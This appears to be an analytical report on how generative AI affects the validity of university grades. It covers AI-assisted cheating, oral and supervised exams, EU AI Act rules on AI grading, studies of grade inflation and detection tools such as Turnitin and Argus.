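An oral exam with an AI examiner, held in a supervised room, can restore a good part of the evidence of understanding that an essay alone no longer provides. Students show understanding when they explain why they chose one method over another and respond sensibly when the examiner challenges the choice. The examiner can also ask about details of a student's project that a general summary of the topic wouldn't cover.

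A good performance still doesn't prove that the student did the original work. Someone could have a chatbot write the report, study it carefully and then answer every question. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept this, arguing that a student who can handle any follow-up question has learned the material. That reasoning holds if the assessment is meant to measure understanding of the project, but not if it is meant to measure writing, programming or the ability to carry out research, since a student can understand work that they couldn't have produced.

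Taking the exam at home weakens the evidence much more. Live-answer assistants work in oral exams too, and tailored questions offer little protection if the assistant also has the project report. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that they can't fully prevent this, and that neither the transcript nor the video would expose a fluent student who repeats the answers naturally. They claim only that cheating this way takes more effort than cheating on unsupervised written work. They didn't measure how many of their students had help.

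Suppose that 90% of students who understand their project pass an oral exam, compared with 20% of those who don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that a student understands the project by 4.5. If half of the students who don't understand it use an AI assistant and pass 90% of the time, that group's overall pass rate rises to 55%, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. These figures are invented, but they show how much cheating can weaken a pass as evidence of understanding.

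Some changes that make the exam fairer may also help those who cheat. A 30-second pause meant to let students think also gives a cheater time to get an answer from an AI assistant. In a typed exam, a student can pass the questions to another chatbot. Challen and Zilles therefore ran their last exam as a pilot in a supervised room, on locked-down university computers, and suggest using unsupervised conversations for practice. Supervision protects the exam's value as evidence of what students know, but it means they can no longer take the exam anywhere at any time, which was the feature New York's students liked best.

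### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act puts AI grading in the same high-risk category as exam monitoring. As Karjus and colleagues explain, the category covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, decide admissions or assign people to educational pathways. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency and human oversight. Karjus and colleagues conclude that a national exam system in the EU can't leave the marking of important exams entirely to a machine.

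Most of these obligations don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (AKOS) gives the same date for the list of uses that includes education. Until then, schools and universities in the EU can use AI graders and exam monitoring without meeting most of the Act's high-risk requirements, though data protection law still applies.

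Human oversight will protect students only if reviewers are willing and able to disagree with the software. In Duolingo's experiment, proctors under the original guidelines upheld half of the fake alerts, and a lecturer with 200 proposed grades to approve may be just as inclined to accept the software's judgment. Reading every essay or transcript carefully would take up much of the time the software saves. Reviewing only the cases where the models disagree is far quicker. In New York, this would have flagged one of the 37 spring exams, but it can't find errors that all the models share.

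## Can grades still be trusted, and what would make them so?

An employer who relies on a transcript assumes that the student did the work, but also, for example, that the exam questions were typical of the subject and that the skills carry over to a job. A grade deserves trust when all the assumptions linking the student's work to the employer's conclusion are true.

### From a mark to a decision

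The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a standard way to examine those steps, which he set out most fully in 2013. Assessors write down each inference between a performance and a decision, then look for evidence against the weakest one. A typical argument has four inferences. The table applies them to a history essay that an LLM wrote and a marker gave 72 out of 100:

| Inference | What someone concludes | What the LLM changes |
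|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The student performed at the level of 72 | The essay may deserve 72, but the LLM did the performing |
| Generalisation | The student would get about 72 on similar questions | This holds only where the student can use an LLM again |
| Extrapolation | The student can weigh evidence in later courses or at work | The mark is almost no evidence of this |
| Decision | The student should pass, or get a place on a master's course | The university acts on an ability that nobody has observed |

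Universities can check whether a student's mark on one essay generalises to others by comparing their marks on different essays. But a student who uses the same chatbot for every essay may get very steady marks, so the check would find nothing wrong.

Extrapolation depends on what the reader of the grade wants to know. If a job involves drafting reports with an LLM, a mark for AI-assisted work might predict performance better than a handwritten exam. But if the LLM did nearly everything, most students would get similar marks, which wouldn't help the employer choose between them.

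Detectors help only with the scoring inference, because they test whether the student did the work. An inaccurate AI grader weakens that inference even when every student is honest.

### One student's result

Suppose that coursework counts for 40% of a module and a supervised exam for 60%. A student who would earn 45 on both submits AI-written coursework instead, and it gets 72:

0.4 × 72 + 0.6 × 45 = 28.8 + 27 = 55.8

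In Britain, 45 is usually a third-class mark and 55.8 a lower second. An honest classmate who earned 55 on both parts would finish behind this student. Although the exam measured the student's level accurately and carried most of the weight, the final mark is almost 11 points too high.

The pass decision is even less safe. With 72 for coursework, a student needs only 18.7 in the exam to reach a pass mark of 40. The university could require 40 in the exam itself, which would protect the pass decision but leave the total at 55.8. It could also cut the coursework's weight to 20%, which would lower the total to 50.4.

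The 27-point gap between the two marks doesn't prove anything about this student, because many people do better with more time and access to books.

### Is validity all that matters?

In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue that universities pay too much attention to cheating itself. In their view, cheating matters mainly because it leaves a university unsure what its students have learned. They therefore treat it as one of several threats to validity, which universities should address "without moralising".

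This view is useful because it covers permitted AI drafting, which can give a lecturer the same misleading 72. It also helps identify the side effects of security measures. A department that replaces a research project with a two-hour exam may reduce cheating but also stop measuring research skills.

But invalid grades aren't the only problem with cheating. Suppose a student who could have written an essay worth 72 has a chatbot write one worth 72 instead. The mark happens to be accurate, but it is unfair to classmates who spent 30 hours on their essays, some of whom may be competing with this student for a scholarship. In nursing or law, the dishonesty itself bears on whether someone should enter the profession.

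Deterrence also matters in its own right, since honest students may change their behaviour if cheating has no consequences. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes students who already felt pushed to use AI, in some cases because they saw it as the most reliable route to a good grade.

Dawson and colleagues' reply works well for exams, because good supervision removes most of the unfair advantage without anyone having to catch a cheat. It is weaker for dissertations, where a supervisor still has to trust that the student didn't invent the data. Validity is the better guide to designing assessments, but universities still need misconduct rules for fairness.

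### Coursework marks against supervised exams

A supervised exam lets a university check its coursework marks without knowing who used AI. If the exam and the coursework measure the same ability, students who do well on one should generally do well on the other.

Even before ChatGPT, supervised and unsupervised scores matched imperfectly. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, cite earlier research in which the same people's scores under the two conditions had correlations of 0.58 and 0.59. *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023), an early study from the ChatGPT period, found that unsupervised scores still correlated with the supervised final, even among the students who relied most on outside resources.

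Topaz and Bahl then analysed a class in which the link had disappeared. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave 86 students a take-home midterm and trusted them not to consult anything. They averaged 96 out of 100. After Serrano announced a supervised final, 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. About 22 of them had perfect midterm scores, according to press reports. The remaining 59 students averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final, and the correlation between their two scores was 0.06.

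Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Others suggested that the final was harder, that students were more anxious, or that scores near 100 could only fall. Topaz and Bahl modelled these explanations and found that the correlation between midterm and final scores should still have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The result could be explained either by midterm answers that weren't the students' own or by a final that tested very different knowledge. Nobody can tell from the scores which of these happened, how many students used AI, or who they were. Either way, students' midterm marks did not predict how they would do in the final.

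Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, examined a longer record, covering six spring terms of a Purdue University programming course with supervised written exams. Their software, also called Argus, checks the saved versions of each student's code and adds points for large sudden additions, unusually fast completion and programming features that the course doesn't teach.

| Spring term | Average Argus score | Correlation with exam results |
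|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near 0 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near 0 |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

In the early years, a student's Argus score was only weakly related to their exam results. By 2026, students with high scores did much worse on exams. That year, staff reviewed suspicious cases by hand and flagged 267 of the 584 students who took the first midterm. Flagged students averaged 61.9% on the exams, against 73.5% for the others. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

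Nobody knows for certain who used AI, and weaker students may have used it more often, so these figures don't show that it lowered anyone's exam results. Whether or not it did, a finished homework program had become poor evidence that the student could write a similar one alone.

In the largest study, *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analysed whole-course grades from 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a Texas university from 2018 to 2025. Chirikov used syllabuses published just before ChatGPT's release to measure each course's share of writing and coding tasks, which AI does well. After the release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses with more of these tasks than in courses with fewer.

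Better learning could also raise grades, but it should raise them in exam-based courses too, so Chirikov checked how much each course relied on homework. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades* reports that A grades rose by an extra 16 points in courses where homework counted for more than the median share. Courses with many oral presentations had no such rise. Chirikov has no data on individual students' AI use, but it is hard to think of another cause that would produce this pattern.

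Chirikov also describes a 2025 study in which Hausman and colleagues compared the same students' results in courses with take-home assessment and courses with in-class assessment at an Israeli university. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the take-home courses rose and bunched together.

A Norwegian study has more dramatic numbers but is harder to interpret. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) covers 1,066 grades in a compulsory course on organisation and leadership. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use any resource, including AI. In 2025 they took it under supervision without aids. The failure rate rose to 18.4%, from between about 2% and 6% in each of the earlier years. Middle grades became rarer, while the share of A grades barely changed.

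The increase in failures would be expected if AI had been helping weak students pass, but the failure rate was already low in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have helped anyone. Students in 2025 also had no books or notes, had less time and sat the exam in a hall. Those changes alone might explain much of the increase, and the study can't separate their effects from the loss of AI. The study is good evidence that the two exam formats aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence about why the results differ.

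In *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, Wang, Xia and Ye (2025) found that homework still partly predicted supervised exam results in a procedural calculus course but hardly did so in more advanced courses. Handwritten homework predicted exam results no better than online homework did, probably because students can copy out an AI solution by hand. The advanced classes had only 25 to 30 students, and the study has no terms from before ChatGPT for comparison.

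*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared how long students on an online mathematics platform took to answer word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, and problems involving graphs. After ChatGPT's release, unsupervised students' times on the word problems fell by 11.6% relative to the graph problems. The gap between the two didn't change in supervised sessions, which makes AI use the most likely explanation.

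AI can also reduce the learning that an exam is meant to measure. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Türkiye. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' scores on mathematics practice by 48%, but they then scored about 17% lower than the control group on an exam without it. A version designed as a tutor raised practice scores even more and didn't cause the drop.

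If the student in the earlier example lost 17% of their exam mark in the same way, the exam mark would fall from 45 to 37.4. The final mark would be 51.2, still well above the 45 they would have earned honestly.

### What England's regulator expects

In November 2026 the Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, and Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching, published a study of these problems. Between June and September they collected the views of more than 300 people, including 91 students or student representatives, according to McVitty (2026) in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*.

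The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without the knowledge those assessments should test. Detectors don't identify AI use reliably, and a university usually can't be certain whether a student followed its AI policy. Many students don't know what that policy allows.

The study relies on interviews, workshops and existing literature, so it can't establish what share of grades are wrong. It is important because it comes from the regulator, which had never before set out in detail how institutions might respond, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026).

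The regulator, the Office for Students, now expects universities to design assessments that confirm students' own knowledge and skills. It considers secure assessment, where conditions control what help students can use, often the most effective way to do this, and it mentions presentations as well as exams. Assessments that allow AI are still acceptable if staff design them carefully enough to measure the intended skills.

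Newspaper coverage made this sound like an order to bring back exams. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, objects that universities can protect assessment without scrapping coursework. The guidance supports Rust's reading. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who work for the two organisations behind the study, also warn that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation.

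McVitty complains instead that most of the findings were already familiar. In McVitty's view, universities know they need to act but lack money and worked examples, and the study offers few such examples.

### Changing the rules or changing the task

Many universities first responded to ChatGPT with rules. A lecturer might label an essay assignment red for no AI, amber for some uses and green for any use. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call such measures "discursive", because they change only what the university tells students and work only if students comply. "Structural" changes alter the task, so students have to complete it differently.

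For example, a red label on a 2,000-word essay does not stop a student from generating all of it. If the student has to write the introduction in a seminar and later answer questions about the argument, the teacher sees some of the work happen. The label may still help honest students know the rules, but it gives the marker no new evidence. According to Academica's *Postsecondary institutions should focus on redrawing assessments rather than AI-related cheating*, Dawson advises instructors to assume that students may use AI for chores such as formatting references.

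Some changes to a task protect it only while AI does the new version badly, whereas supervision doesn't become weaker just because models get better at writing. A study from the Open University, which teaches mainly at a distance, recommends questions that ask students to play a role, address a particular audience or reflect on specific examples from their work. These may be better questions anyway, but a student can describe their workplace to a chatbot, and the MIT committee found that AI could complete almost every written assignment there.

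The University of Sydney's "two-lane" policy divides assessments into secure ones, which students complete in person under supervision, and open ones, which are unsupervised and allow AI. Secure assessments establish what students can do, and open ones help them learn, including how to work with AI. The University of Bath uses a similar model, which Fleming and Harrison-Graves praise.

The model solves the problem of unenforceable rules, but open work can still distort grades if it earns marks. The 40% coursework in the earlier example would add the same 10.8 points if the university called it open and allowed AI. To prevent this, a university could give open work little weight or let only secure assessments decide the degree class. Students might then put less effort into open work, even though they are supposed to learn from it.

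Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Safety Agency (TEQSA), has pushed universities in the same direction. Its 2023 guidance advised them to combine several kinds of assessment instead of relying on one. In 2025 it described three routes: planning secure assessment across a whole degree, putting at least one secure task in every subject, or mixing the two. Dawson helped lead an assessment project that TEQSA funded, according to QAA, the UK's quality agency for higher education.

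Planning secure assessments across a whole degree can save a lot of work. A degree with 24 modules would need 24 secure assessments if each module had one, but perhaps only six or eight if staff placed them where students have to combine what they learned in several modules. But a student could then use AI to pass a first-year module and reach the second year before anyone noticed what they hadn't learned.

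### What secure assessment costs

In 2024 the think tank Policy Exchange sent freedom-of-information requests to 120 UK universities. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*, 78% relied on remote online exams for marks that counted, and only 10% monitored all of them. Some universities are changing their exams quickly. Topaz and Bahl report that scheduled take-home finals at Princeton fell from 168 to 49 between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

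Staff time is the most obvious cost. Giving 200 students a 15-minute oral exam each takes 50 hours, or 100 staff hours with two examiners, not counting written feedback. AI examiners could reduce this, though students would still need a supervised room. *The perfect storm* warns that universities are turning to methods that can be among the most expensive available while budgets are shrinking. When a commenter on Aformeziem's article called the take-home essay the "massproduced hamburger of assessment", Aformeziem agreed that the price of alternatives is a large part of why universities chose detection software.

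Disabled students may need extra time, a separate room, or software that reads text aloud or takes dictation. A university can provide these in a secure exam, but it costs more and each student has to arrange it. A time limit can also reduce validity. If a history exam is meant to measure how well students argue, it fails to do so when a student with dyslexia argues well but runs out of time. Some disabled students use AI to overcome such barriers, so a secure assessment may remove help they rely on in the rest of their course.

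Distance learners chose their course because they can't easily travel. They may live abroad, care for relatives or be in prison. ACCA and the LSAT's organisers accepted that candidates would have to travel when they moved most exams back to centres, but a professional body might hold only a few high-stakes exams a year, while a degree has dozens of assessments. A distance university could use secure assessment at only a few points in the degree and arrange local test centres for those.

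Timed exams also leave out skills that students can't show in three hours, such as searching an archive, abandoning a bad hypothesis or revising a draft after criticism. An exam built around short answers may therefore repair the scoring inference but weaken extrapolation.

Replacing several assignments with one exam can weaken generalisation as well, since luck with the questions matters more. A standard formula estimates how reliable the average of k similar tasks is, if a single task has reliability r:

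reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one essay has a reliability of 0.5, four coursework essays together have a reliability of 0.8, and two exam essays have 0.67. The coursework essays are the better measure as long as students write them, because consistent scores on essays written by an LLM don't measure the students' ability.

Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, rejected the regulator's approach. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), Coate argued that pushing a return to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do about AI. According to the article's summary, Coate's objection is that exams test students' skills poorly. Many graduates will use AI at work, and a handwritten exam can't show how well they check or improve its output.

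That is a strong argument against using only exams, but a university that left its unsupervised essays unchanged and kept reading them as evidence of unaided ability would know even less about its students. Supervised assessment can also include AI. Students could work on university computers with an approved chatbot, and examiners could record what the students asked it and which mistakes they caught.

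### Why universities drop or keep detectors

Universities leave Turnitin or switch off its detector for different reasons, which news coverage can conflate. Some object to the detector's errors. The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using it in September 2025 because it was unreliable and risked wrongful accusations, and Curtin University in Australia did the same in January 2026. Aformeziem presents both decisions as responses to unreliable tools. Washington State University had similar concerns. The University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection* states that Oxford endorses no detector for academic decisions.

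Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton won't renew its Turnitin contract because it fears the company might train AI on student work. Turnitin denies this. Newcastle University gave a similar reason when it decided to stop using Turnitin by the end of the 2026–27 academic year.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as training AI. In *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026), Turnitin says it trains a classifier to recognise AI text but not a generative model. The universities are worried about new licence terms on processing student work with AI tools, which even a perfectly accurate detector wouldn't resolve. Turnitin postponed the terms after the universities protested.

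The University of Westminster had several reasons for leaving Turnitin. It found that running more than one submission system confused students, and that plagiarism software did little against AI-written work. It also described AI detectors as probabilistic, with a recognised risk of false positives. Southampton, Newcastle and Westminster are all giving up Turnitin's whole service, including text matching, so their decisions can't be read simply as rejections of AI detection.

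Some institutions still have good reasons to use a detector. Jisc (2025), which advises British colleges and universities on technology, observes that opinion has turned decisively against automated detection, but that this often leaves human detection as the only check unless staff redesign the assessment. Markers who rely on instinct also make mistakes, as the planted exam scripts at Reading showed, and nobody can check their error rate. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main British exam boards, accepts detectors as one part of a wider assessment of whether work is authentic.

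Purdue's experience supports using software to decide what people should examine first. Three staff members spent about eight hours each reviewing the students with the highest scores. The median review took 1.5 minutes, compared with more than ten minutes for someone working through the raw files. Among the top 150 students, they found only four cases with too little evidence to pursue.

Those four cases don't give an error rate, because the reviewers knew Argus had ranked the students as suspicious, which may have influenced them, as fake alerts influenced Duolingo's proctors. Argus also had every saved version of a student's code, while an essay detector has only the final text. Triage can also create more cases than a department can handle. If each of the 267 flagged students had a 30-minute meeting with one staff member, the meetings alone would take more than 130 hours.

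Deterrence is the other argument for keeping detectors, but the evidence for it is thin. Supervision seems to deter cheating. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2020 study of two online courses in which average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower after webcam monitoring began. The researchers attributed this mostly to less cheating, though stress may also have played a part. But webcam monitoring takes place during the exam, whereas detectors are used on finished text, which students can test on other detectors before they submit it.

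Discouragingly, the average Argus score at Purdue almost tripled between 2025 and 2026, even though students knew that the server automatically saved versions of their code. But they may not have expected anyone to study those versions for signs of AI use, so this isn't a direct test of deterrence either.

A university could test whether a detector deters students from using AI. It could announce in half of its course sections, chosen at random, that a detector would check all coursework, and then compare the gap between coursework and supervised exam marks in the two groups. If the detector is a deterrent, the gap should be smaller in the sections that received the announcement. The test wouldn't require accusing anyone.
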